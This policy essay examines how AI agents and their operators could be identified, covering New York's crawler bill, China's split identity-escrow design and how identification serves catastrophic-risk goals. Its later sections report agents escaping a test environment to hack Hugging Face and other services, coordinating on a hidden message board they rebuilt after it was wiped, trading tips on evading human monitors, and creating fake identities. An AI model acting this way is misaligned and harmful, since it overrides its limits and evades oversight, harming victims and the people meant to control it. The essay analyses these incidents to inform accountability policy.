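### Anonymous agents in 2026

Lawmakers have recently begun to ask for operators' names, at least for crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act. EFF said in July that the bill would require anyone crawling a news site to reveal who operated the crawler and every possible future use of the data. Publishers could also obtain court orders to unmask an unidentified crawler without evidence that it had broken the law. In early August, while the bill awaited Governor Hochul's decision, the Internet Archive (2026) warned that the bill could eliminate useful bots along with abusive ones.

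Publishers have real grievances. The head of New York's broadcasting association told Bloomberg Government that bots were besieging news sites (*New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*, 2026), and EFF accepts that aggressive crawling can slow a site down. A similar federal bill followed in late July, written by the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association (AdExchanger, *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*).

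EFF's best example against disclosure is The Markup, a non-profit news site that investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated rivals. The Markup made its crawlers look like ordinary Firefox browsers so that its reporters could see the same results as shoppers. Labelling the crawlers as bots would have been almost as damaging as naming their operator, because Amazon could then have blocked them. EFF would rather restrict the behaviour that overloads websites, whoever is responsible. In a letter, EFF and other civil society groups urged Hochul to veto the bill, objecting especially to unmasking people without any showing of misconduct or injury.

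*McIntyre* gives less direct support for protecting the anonymity of crawler operators, since a crawler mostly reads rather than speaks. Lamo and Calo left crawlers out of their analysis for a similar reason. They were concerned with bots that start conversations with the public.

EFF is also wary of identifiers that don't name anyone. In a post that Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, it warns that websites could admit only preapproved, cryptographically authenticated bots and charge them for access. Researchers and archivists who couldn't pay would lose access even if they stayed anonymous. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose could have the same effect, depending on who decides which agents to admit.

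Some groups want people to be able to recognise agents without learning who uses them. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* calls for enforced transparency and a standard right to "kick AI out", but also insists that the data users give their agents should be protected from subpoena. That last demand goes too far, because it could have stopped a court from obtaining the instructions that Rathbun's operator gave the agent. Two other nonprofits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, backed Amazon in its dispute with Perplexity. Koetsier reports in *AI Agents And Identity* that they argued agents should have to identify themselves as non-human, which would still let a shopper's agent keep the shopper's name private.

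### Sales, acts and pamphlets

The civil-liberties case is weaker for most commercial agents, which have little in common with McIntyre's leaflets. US courts give commercial speech less protection and often allow rules that require sellers to disclose facts. Lamo and Calo point out that some products must already carry the name and place of business of their manufacturer, packer or distributor. An agent selling goods has no better claim to anonymity than those companies. Lamo and Calo also suggest that lawmakers who want to regulate bots might start with commercial ones. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends widening the commercial part of SB 1001, partly so that the law looks less like an attack on political speech.

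Lawmakers can also require identification for an agent's actions but not for the opinions it publishes. *McIntyre* offers some support for this. The Court distinguished Ohio's law from a rule it had previously approved that required people to report campaign spending, because a record of spending reveals less about someone's thoughts than a signed leaflet does. A similar rule for agents could apply when they take payments, sign contracts or rent servers. Hadfield's registration proposal already works this way. An operator could then publish a political pamphlet anonymously through an agent but would have to be identifiable to sell anything through it. The bot that guesses passwords at a power company isn't expressing an opinion, so *McIntyre* gives its operator little help.

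Rathbun is a harder case because the agent did its main harm by publishing something. But US courts already have tests for when to unmask an anonymous speaker in a defamation case. The most common ones, which Lamo and Calo trace to a New Jersey case called *Dendrite*, require the person suing to notify the speaker, identify the false statements and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The court then weighs the harm of unmasking the speaker against the harm to the person suing.

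This seems a better model than New York's crawler bill, since operators would keep their anonymity until someone had shown good reason to remove it. But a court can't order anyone to reveal a name that nobody has recorded. Identity escrow, in which a third party records the operator's name and reveals it only under set conditions, is meant to solve that problem.

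## Recording who the operator is without telling the counterpart

Identity escrow ties an agent to a legal person without showing other people who that person is. Number plates work roughly this way in many countries, where a stranger can read a plate but can't look up the owner's name.

He et al. trace the term "identity escrow" to a 1998 paper by Kilian and Petrank, and the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum, who argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying all their users. Companies that now sell identity systems for agents mostly take the opposite approach. They treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, and the platform can see who is responsible for each agent.

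If one company kept the escrow record, with every operator's name stored beside the identifiers of their agents, an employee could sell the list or a hacker could steal it. The Chinese national system that He and colleagues describe therefore splits the record between two state agencies, so that one holds the operator's name and the other holds the link to the agent.

### How the Chinese design works

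Suppose a woman in Wuhan wants an agent to resell concert tickets on a website that admits only agents with a verified person behind them. She would go through four steps:

1. She proves her identity once, with a face scan, through an app run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency, a confirmation and a reference number but not her name. Any other organisation would get a different number for her.
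2. The Center issues her a digital identifier, which its own records tie to the reference number.
3. She installs the Center's software wherever her agent runs and links the agent to her identifier. The agent has a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The Center registers the public one and issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind the agent. For a second agent, she would repeat only this step.
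4. China's internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

(A company would verify itself against the state's register of organisations instead.)

The ministry contributes an existing service. *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025) reports that a regulation in force since 15 July 2025 lets people get an "internet code" of letters and digits that contains no readable identity details. The agent system uses the service's anonymous mode, but the service can also return people's actual names to specially authorised government agencies.

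Each time the agent lists a ticket, it sends the website a fresh proof based on its credential, and the website checks and stores the proof. The agent can also sign messages with its private key, which gives a buyer good evidence that this agent sent them. If the Center revokes the credential, the agent's next request to the website fails.

If the agent sells the same seat to forty people and one of them complains, the police can get the agent's address from the website. The authorities then compel the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, and use that number to compel the Ministry of Public Security to hand over the seller's name. Even then, the Center doesn't learn the name, and the ministry doesn't learn which agent the request concerned.

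| Party | What it can learn if everyone follows the procedure |
|---|---|
| Website | That a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent, the agent's address, and what the agent did on the site |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location on the network |
| State Information Center | Which agents belong to the same person, but not who that is |
| Ministry of Public Security | Who the person is, and presumably that they have enrolled, but not which agents are theirs |
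| Court or police, after compelling both agencies | Who the operator is |

This improves on a single database because the website has no names to leak or sell, and someone who broke into one agency would get only half the record. An operator hiding from a violent former partner could use the system without any website being able to look up their name.

### Stronger attribution makes agents easier to follow

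Recording more of an agent's activity in an escrow system makes it easier to prove which agent did something, but also easier to track that agent. He et al. describe four levels of detail. A service can record nothing, require a proof when an agent connects, require one with every request, or have the agent sign every message as well.

In the ticket case, a proof given when the agent connects would show only that it was on the site that evening. Proofs with every request would link the agent to all forty sales. Signed messages would also let a buyer show that the agent had promised a front-row seat. The Chinese design requires a proof with every request, but only at services that choose to ask for one.

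Every proof a website receives from an agent carries the same identifier, so the site can build a history of what the agent has done there. The agent's address is also the same everywhere, so two websites could pool their histories. If an agent books one family's dental appointments and orders their groceries, the pooled record will probably reveal who they are without anyone opening the escrow. He et al. accept that no identity system can prevent this. Someone whose agent posts political criticism therefore risks being identified if the same agent also books their train tickets.

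Running separate agents for separate purposes helps, because websites can't see that the agents share an operator unless they are sub-agents that share their parent's key. But the State Information Center can see it, and could build a profile of everything one person's agents are registered to do. It would then need only the ministry's half to put a name to the profile. The designers could have prevented this by using a new reference number for each agent, but they point out that this would have made it harder to trace or cut off all of a person's agents at once.

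Some researchers would rather make agents harder to track. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* says ordinary authentication leaks information, including which sessions belong to the same agent. But without that information, a website might not recognise an agent that has caused trouble before.

The Chinese design would let services keep detailed records of payments and contracts but very few of opinions, since a discussion forum could admit agents without any proof. It would also let the forum demand a proof for every post.

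### Who should hold the name

State escrow is one of three arrangements that He and colleagues compare. In the second, operators hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal each time, as people will with the EU's digital identity wallet. The third also puts the record in escrow but uses cryptography to split the power to open it among several holders.

| | Held by the user | Held by the state | Split by cryptography |
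|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reveal the name | The operator | Authorities that compel both agencies | A set number of holders acting together |
| If the operator won't cooperate | The credential leads nowhere | Tracing still works | Tracing still works if enough holders agree |
| Main protection against abuse | The operator's own choice | Law and procedure | Mathematics |
| Main weakness | Accountability is voluntary | One state controls both halves | It is hard to run nationally, and absent holders can block a lawful trace |

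User-held credentials give an operator the most control, which is a serious drawback for anyone the operator has cheated. People building a rival arrangement add that an agent may make thousands of decisions, far too many for its operator to consider what to disclose each time. They also question the EU wallet's privacy. EU law forbids credential issuers from tracking how people use their credentials, but under the current technical framework a credential carries the same signature every time someone shows it. An issuer that got hold of a website's records could recognise its own signature and work out whose credential it was. These critics have a competing interest, but their claim about the signature is specific and others can check it.

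Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, defend a version with no central registrar. They argue that central registration suits agents badly because people and programs can copy, fork and retire them at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another. In their scheme, anyone can create an identifier for an agent from a cryptographic key, and a time-limited authorisation ties the agent's actions to a human. But the human's identifier can be self-made too, so a claimant who follows the trail might only reach another pseudonym. Their proposal to tie collateral to an agent's actions in advance is more promising for victims, because a large enough deposit could in principle compensate them without anyone learning the operator's name.

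The cryptographic split relies on the fact that a secret can be divided into shares that are useless on their own. Suppose the key to an operator's record is a number. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give five organisations one point each from elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the key. A single organisation learns nothing, because a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. A parabola would raise the number needed to three, and in general it takes *k* points to fix a curve of degree *k* − 1. (Practical schemes are more elaborate, so that the holders can open one record without ever assembling a key that opens them all.)

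He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design. They didn't adopt it because they were building on the ministry's existing service, and a cryptographic split would have meant re-engineering the whole national system. They also point out that the state would in practice appoint the holders, which is a fair objection to a purely domestic scheme. Giving an indispensable share to an organisation abroad would answer that objection, but would also let the organisation block legitimate investigations.

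They suggest choosing between the arrangements by asking whether operators have more reason to fear companies or the state. Escrow protects operators better against companies, because companies never see the operator's name. If the state is the greater threat, operators should hold their own credentials. Where courts can't restrain the authority that traces people, they advise "do not deploy escrow here".

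This test is difficult to apply partly because people in the same country fear different things. A single national system can't suit both a small trader, who may mainly want to keep their name and home address from online marketplaces, and a critic of the government, who needs protection from the police.

### Where the split can fail

The barrier between the two Chinese agencies is administrative, so no software blocks an improper request. He and colleagues state that the Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies. They leave open whether China's courts restrain those authorities well enough to pass the paper's own test. The courts seem unlikely to do so for political speech, since they work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

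The two halves of the record are probably also less separate than they seem. The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police, and law-enforcement bodies are among those allowed to trace an agent. Police investigators who got the reference number from the State Information Center would then ask their own ministry for the name. A joint venture operates the registry, so the Center's half is not purely in state hands either. The Center owns a majority of the venture, and Red Date Technology, the Hong Kong company that helped develop the platform, is a shareholder.

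He and colleagues argue that having to compel two agencies at least leaves two separate records. Each agency may log its own step, but nobody can combine the logs to see how often the authorities have identified an operator, or why. Nobody notifies the operator either, whereas the *Dendrite* test in the United States requires an attempt to do so. The paper calls for an independent body that could compare the two logs, regular reviews of when tracing is allowed, and published statistics. Without such measures, the authorities could extend tracing from serious fraud to minor infractions, and outsiders would have no reliable way of noticing.

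The system can also shut down all of a person's agents without revealing who the person is. Hadfield's proposal would revoke one agent's registration at a time, but the Center could block the person's reference number, and with it every agent linked to that number. The Center is supposed to do this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, though it has the technical means to act alone. According to He and colleagues, it is still unsettled which agencies may ask, whether existing credentials would stop working, and how a blocked operator could appeal. Those questions matter about as much as the rules on tracing to someone who earns a living through agents.

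Fraudsters can also pay someone else to register. Werbach and colleagues expect a black market, and the Chinese design makes it more attractive because the ministry checks a person's face only once, so a stand-in who passes that check can link any number of agents. The Center could look for people with implausibly many agents, but only by using the same power to profile operators that makes the system a privacy concern.

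The operators of foreign agents mostly can't be traced. If a company in Lagos that has never registered in China runs an agent that cheats a buyer in Wuhan, neither agency has a record of the company. Countries have no agreement to recognise each other's agent credentials. He and colleagues predict that countries whose courts restrain the authorities will refuse tracing requests from countries whose courts don't, and that the market for agents' services will split between these two groups.

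International work on the problem has barely begun. In July, the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, announced a group to develop frameworks for trusted identity for people and AI agents (ITU, 2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for a European audience, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that a few weeks earlier a Chinese standards official had cited the lack of international consensus on agent identity as a reason for China to move first.

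### Has it launched?

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system had been built, was being tested internally and was due to open to the public in the third quarter. No public report of a launch seems to have appeared by early December. The launch may have been delayed, or it may have happened without publicity.

Chinese media have reported on two other schemes that are easy to mistake for it. One is the set of identity codes under the GB/Z 185-2026 standards. Organisers of an event in Beijing issued the first 2,000 or so in July, according to CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The other is an identity network for agents run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that a centre in Xiamen began a trial run on 18 September, after one in Beijing. By 9 October the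 academy was inviting companies, universities and developers to apply for access (Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*).

That network registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find each other. An official at the academy told Xiamen Daily that it was meant to help establish who an agent is, whom it represents and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Neither news report mentions splitting the record between agencies or explains who could learn an operator's name, so the trial isn't evidence that the escrow design works.

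One part of the escrow system may already be public. In April, CNNIC and two companies released a domain name system for agents, according to GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entity internet domain system and AI intelligent entity gateway system released* (2026). In the escrow design, CNNIC issues agents' addresses, but it isn't clear that it would use this domain name system to do so.

Almost everything known about the escrow design comes from people with a stake in it. Yifan He, the paper's lead author, founded and runs Red Date, and the other authors work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the body that verifies organisations. *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024), a set of slides, describes a similar, earlier identity project that Red Date developed with a subsidiary of the Ministry of Public Security. In that project the ministry both held people's identity data and issued their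 digital identifiers, so having another agency issue the identifiers is a step towards privacy.

The paper is unusually frank about the design's faults, but it contains no deployment data, and outsiders can't reproduce a closed state system. He and his colleagues have committed to a list of questions for a later version, including how much misuse occurred and how often the authorities traced someone. They promise not to present a low number of traces as a success, since it could just mean that few people had linked their agents. They also warn that some of the figures are government data and may never be published.

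## What each catastrophic-risk goal needs to know

Much of the interest in tracking AI agents comes from people who worry about catastrophes, such as an attack that cuts off a region's power, an engineered epidemic, or an agent that keeps acting after everyone has lost control of it. A court can usually remedy some of the limited damage done by a defamatory blog post or a dishonest ticket seller. Compensation is a poor answer to catastrophic harm, so it matters more who knows what while there is still time to act.

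Better information about AI agents could serve at least seven goals: stopping mass manipulation, preventing help with biological or cyber attacks, noticing when many agents act together, halting an agent while it is acting, attributing harm afterwards, deterring careless operators, and containing an agent that no one controls. This section starts with an intrusion in July 2026 because the victim learned that it was dealing with an AI several days before it learned whose AI it was.

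### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents ran the whole attack. The company worked this out from evidence on its own machines, but it didn't know which model the agents used or who was running them. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

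Hugging Face's staff used their own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. But they ended the intrusion as they would have against a human team, by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials.

The operator turned out to be OpenAI. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, and that agents stuck on very hard tasks had broken out of the test environment to look for the answers elsewhere.

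OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it was behind the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together the sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI's staff. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, it discovered that agents had been attacking its own network. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the intruder was its own, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

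For four days, OpenAI knew that an AI had attacked Hugging Face and thought it might be another victim, but didn't know that it could switch the agents off itself. OpenAI says the agents were attacking its internal network from 13 to 19 July, which covers most of those four days. If Hugging Face had been able to look up the agents' operator when it caught them early that week, a phone call might have ended the attack on OpenAI several days sooner. The stolen credentials eventually served as an agent identifier, but only because the two companies happened to compare them.

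### Halting an agent in mid-course

An agent's operator, the company hosting its model, or a service whose account it is using may be able to halt it, but they have to learn which agent it is before it finishes. They may have only hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a profit-seeking attacker whose team of agents compromised the credentials in less than a working day.

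Suppose an agent starts guessing passwords at a power company at 02:00 on a Sunday and gets into a contractor's account at 02:04. An alert wakes the on-call engineer at 02:09. The table shows what might happen next, depending on what she learns about the intruder.

| Time | Nothing | That it is an AI | A persistent identifier | The operator, with a staffed emergency line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:09 | She sees the contractor logging in at an odd hour | She knows it isn't the contractor | She sees an agent that the company never authorised | She sees whose agent it is |
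| 02:15 | She is still trying to reach the contractor | She locks the contractor's account | She blocks the agent everywhere on the network | She locks the account and calls the operator |
| 02:21 | The agent is copying maintenance files | The agent returns through another account, and she can't tell whether it is the same one | The agent tries another account and fails | The operator stops the agent |
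| 02:40 | She cuts off all remote access, including the repair crews' | She cuts off all remote access, including the repair crews' | She sends the identifier to other power companies | The operator finds that the agent had started on a second company, and warns it |
| 09:00 | Police have an internet address | Police have an internet address | Police ask whoever issued the identifier | Police know whom to question |

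Knowing that the intruder is an AI saves her about six minutes, which is useful, but it doesn't give her anyone to call or any way to recognise the agent when it comes back.

The example overstates how useful identifiers are, since a criminal would prefer an agent without one. The power company could refuse anyone without an identifier, but that would lock out its human staff, who log in through the same page. Chan and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that services dealing with both agents and other visitors would struggle to impose such a requirement. Identifiers that the model's host attaches, whether or not the user wants them, would at least cover many careless users, and possibly an agent that has escaped from a laboratory test.

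The emergency line helps only if the operator is honest. If the operator ordered the attack, the engineer's call warns them, and she would do better to call the company hosting the agent. A name without a working contact is also little use at 02:15, because the firm's office may not open until Monday. Shambaugh, by contrast, seems to have got MJ Rathbun switched off by writing to an operator whose name he never learned.

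### Noticing many agents acting together

One agent moving money between accounts is unremarkable, but a vast number doing it at once could crash a market. Chan and colleagues give this sort of example in the 2024 paper, along with price-fixing, which no agent can do alone. Those who can see many agents at once, such as platforms, model hosts and regulators, need to notice this collective behaviour. They have to recognise each agent over time and work out which ones belong together.

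If every agent carries an AI label, a platform can count the agents, but it can't tell from the labels whether ten thousand of them belong to one person or to ten thousand different people.

In 2026, researchers had to work out such connections without proper identifiers. AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki called DseWiki, where they traded tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Volunteers then looked for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own agent and told it to search for the others' identifying traces, including their odd names. He soon found sites that the original report hadn't mentioned.

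Makeshift identifiers like these are unreliable because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and agents don't always leave a name. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) describes three intrusions that the nonprofit Transluce recognised as the work of AI agents. Transluce attributed two of them to OpenAI's agents, at the data service Data USA and an Australian government health statistics site. It remained unclear who was running the agents in the third, a similar-looking attack on a digital library at the University of New Mexico.

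A good identifier for this purpose would be hard to forge and would show which agents share an operator, but it wouldn't need to name the operator. The reference numbers in China's escrow design could meet these requirements.

Someone also has to monitor what identified agents do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI knew whose agents were in its own test environment, and one of its teams had seen message board activity in late May, but the people leading the security response in early July didn't grasp its significance.

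### Stopping mass manipulation

AI disclosure is most clearly useful against manipulation, because the person at risk is the one who receives the notice. A voter who learns that a Fresno nurse describing the closure of her ward is an AI knows that both the nurse and the closure were invented. Persuasion experiments are needed to measure how much such a notice weakens the message.

Identifiers would help a platform detect that one operator is behind five thousand accounts, and the sponsor's name would help voters see who is paying. AI labels don't provide this information. The company supplying the AI may also be able to act without telling the audience anything. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that people linked to China were using ChatGPT to stir up American opposition to data centres and tariffs, and it banned a cluster of accounts (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*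 (2026)). By PC Gamer's account, the operation had achieved almost nothing, so it is weak evidence about how to stop a campaign that is working.

### Preventing help with biological or cyber attacks

Someone who asks an AI to help with an attack already knows that it is an AI. The company whose model is about to help, or a supplier that has received an order for dangerous materials, needs to know who is asking before it provides anything. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that agents as capable as human scientists could help groups without expertise develop biological or chemical weapons. They add that the authorities will need ways to identify malicious users, but an epidemic may have started by the time the authorities identify them.

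When Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked them. Material from a real attack looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it, and the providers couldn't tell which they were. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (OpenAI, 2026), which gives approved defenders access to its models' security abilities. The provider needs to know who these defenders are but doesn't need to tell anyone else.

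A similar check makes sense in biology. If an agent orders materials for a laboratory, the supplier should know which laboratory is buying them and whether it has a legitimate use for them. A notice that the customer is an AI might prompt the supplier to ask about both.

Open-weight models like the one that rescued Hugging Face's investigation also let people avoid a provider's checks, because anyone with suitable hardware can download one and run it without an account. In those cases, the supplier of physical materials may be the last party able to ask for a name.

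### Attributing harm and deterring carelessness

Knowing that an AI carried out an attack gives investigators a clue at most. In November 2026, Google said that "Russian-speaking" hackers had used exploit_agent to run what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Hugging Face had described an attack by OpenAI's agents in similar terms in July, though no human had ordered that one. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) writes that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Defenders can learn a good deal from those traces about how an attack worked, but "Russian-speaking" describes far too many people to identify a defendant.

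Records also have to outlast the agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked through many temporary virtual machines that soon disappeared. Chan and colleagues (2024) point out that some harms emerge only after an agent has stopped running, so companies may need to keep its logs much longer than the agent itself.

Deterrence requires operators to know in advance that others can trace their agents to them. Labelling an agent as an AI doesn't deter them, because the label doesn't identify them. It's less clear how much identification would improve the behaviour of careless operators who mean no harm. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack. Attaching his name to the assistant probably wouldn't have changed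 what he did, because few people would expect such a request to lead to a hack.

Companies that build and test agents should respond more, since they see many incidents and have more to lose. After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to itself, it locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. One of its staff said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI came forward on its own, so we can't tell how much of this response came from public blame and how much from alarm at what its agents had done. Having its name and reputation at stake hadn't prevented the attack.

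### Containing an agent that no one controls

If an operator can no longer stop an agent, the operator's name still helps people find out how the agent works, what its instructions were and which accounts it uses. But containing the agent depends on the companies that supply its computing power, money and network access. They have to recognise the agent and its copies quickly, so they need an identifier that the agent can't remove or replace.

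Reliably identifying who stands behind an AI may be hard. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake online identities to try to get into secure systems (Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). A registry that accepted such identities would help the agent more than the people trying to trace it.

Knowing only which visitors are agents could help here. Chan and colleagues (2025) propose agent channels, separate entrances to an online service for agents' traffic. If a malicious text were spreading from agent to agent like a computer worm, the service could close the agents' entrance and leave the human one open. It wouldn't need to know which agents were infected or who ran them. This fails if a fugitive agent comes in through the human entrance.

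People disagree about whether any agent has yet escaped control in this sense. Many headlines called OpenAI's agents rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). He thinks the agents cheated on a test, which would make the incident mainly a case of carelessness.

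Woodward seems right on the point that matters for containment, because OpenAI could stop the test runs once it understood what was happening. Still, the agents had rebuilt their message board within days of OpenAI wiping the original. When moderators began deleting pages on DseWiki, one agent told the others where to find a backup. Fortune reports that activity there stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI, which suggests the operator could still control the agents when the wiki's moderators could not.

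### The goals compared

| Goal | Who must learn it, and when | "This is an AI" | Persistent identifier | Named operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping mass manipulation (disputed) | The audience, at contact; platforms, during the campaign | Helps the audience directly | Shows which accounts belong together | Shows whose interests the campaign serves |
| Preventing help with biological or cyber attacks | The model's provider or a supplier, before helping | Little use | Helps to enforce earlier bans | Main need, though it can stay private |
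| Noticing many agents acting together | Platforms, hosts or regulators, as it happens | Gives a count | Main need, if it shows common operators | Seldom needed |
| Halting an agent in mid-course | Anyone who can cut it off, within minutes or hours | Saves a little time | Main need | Useful with a working contact |
| Attributing harm afterwards | Investigators and courts, afterwards | A clue | Links the act to the agent | Links the agent to a defendant |
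| Deterring careless operators (disputed) | Operators, in advance, that others can trace them | No use | Useful if it leads to the operator | Main need |
| Containing an agent that no one controls (disputed) | Hosts, cloud and payment companies, at once | Useful if agents have a separate channel | Main need, if the agent can't shed it | Gives background information |

Disclosure does little for most of these goals, partly because the person who receives it often can't do much with it. A pensioner who hears that the caller is an AI can hang up, but can't stop the same agent from calling ten thousand other people. The telephone company could stop those calls, but a spoken notice doesn't reach it.

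Many victims never talk to their attacker. OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face incident its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The account holders weren't talking to an agent, so it had no opportunity to tell them that it was an AI or who was behind it.

When AI agents deal with each other, there may be no human to inform. A trading agent could probably assume that its counterpart is an AI without being told, and telling it doesn't alert anyone who might worry about a market crash. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act doesn't cover most exchanges of this kind. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that agents may need to see one another's identifiers, which could at least let them avoid an agent that has caused trouble.

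An AI label also doesn't identify anyone to contact. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis. The account names on DseWiki gave him more information than an AI label would have, because many of them pointed to a particular company. Even so, he hadn't heard from OpenAI when Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters first asked him. A few hours after Reuters presented its findings to OpenAI, he received an unsigned email, which he said fell "considerably short of what I expected from OpenAI".

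A label also gives the authorities nothing useful to revoke, unlike a registration or a credential, because cancelling an agent's right to call itself an AI would have no effect.

### What disclosure does contribute

Disclosure can protect people from trusting an AI too much, as well as from being manipulated by one. Chan and colleagues (2024) worry that people will rely on agents for legal or financial decisions and fail to notice mistakes outside their own expertise. Someone who knows that advice came from an AI has a reason to check it. For example, a control room engineer who knows that an AI wrote an urgent instruction may call a colleague before shutting anything down. An attacker will leave the notice out, but it can still help when a company's own agent gives a bad instruction.

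Some activities only work if the participants are human. Matplotlib kept certain easy tasks for people who were learning to contribute, and a public consultation loses much of its value if agents write most of the replies. If agents declare themselves, the organisers can turn them away without asking who sent them, so operators can stay anonymous. Disclosure doesn't keep out agents whose operators lie, so one person with many undeclared agents can still swamp an online vote.

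Disclosure also makes agents easier to count. When COUNTER, which sets standards for measuring the use of online publications, held a consultation on AI, respondents wanted a separate "Agent" category to help librarians tell their readers' activity from that of bots (NISO, 2026). The cybersecurity firm Human Security found that AI-driven internet traffic nearly tripled in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). More than 95% of it went to retail, media and travel. Agents accounted for a tiny but fast-growing share of all traffic. From a similar count, a regulator could learn that agents were becoming common in banking or electricity supply, without operators being named. The count would miss some of the agents that matter most, because their operators have reason to hide them.

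### Where identification runs out

Naming a hostile state doesn't make it stop. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to hackers sponsored by the Chinese government. They had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded (The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, 2025). Anthropic could ban the accounts because they were using its service, but it couldn't bring the hackers before a court. A government can also give its agents as many genuine-looking identities as it likes. Attribution still has diplomatic uses, such as justifying sanctions, but those are slow and uncertain.

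Other operators can be sued but can't pay. Arbel and colleagues note that the person behind an agent may be "judgment-proof", meaning they own too little to cover the damages. Catastrophes make this problem much worse. A student with $5,000 in savings has the same amount to lose in damages whether their agent causes $10,000 of harm or $10 billion. Even the largest companies couldn't compensate everyone harmed by a serious epidemic. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives operators too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. This is an argument for safety requirements that apply before an agent starts running, and perhaps for compulsory insurance.

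A recorded name may also belong to the wrong person, such as a paid stand-in or someone whose credentials an agent stole. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using other people's accounts, so investigators who relied on the account names would have started with Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the attack.

Finally, the person identified may be unable to help. Arbel and colleagues include death among the reasons a principal may be beyond the law's reach. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, like Tenner's, could in principle keep renting a server after its operator died. Even with a perfect record of the operator's identity, the authorities would then have to find the server.

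### Incident data that would settle the disputed rows

The Hugging Face incident is informative because the two companies' accounts give separate dates for detecting the intruder, finding the operator and stopping the agents. Few public accounts of AI-run attacks do this. If incident reports routinely included those times, when the victim realised it was facing an AI, and which information finally let someone act, researchers could measure how much time each piece of information saves.

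They also need to know how often nothing goes wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes tests in July in which the AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Most public incidents are reported without the total number of attempts, so a rise in reports could mean that agents are behaving worse or only that there are more agents.

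For deterrence, the most useful comparison would be between services that start requiring verified operators and similar services that don't. If harmful actions per thousand agent runs fell only on the services with the requirement, that would be evidence that identification deters harm, but researchers would have to check that careless operators hadn't moved elsewhere. For manipulation, researchers would need to know how many people a campaign reached before it ended, and whether readers, the platform or the AI's supplier exposed it. If suppliers repeatedly stopped campaigns early, that would suggest that account records matter more than labels.

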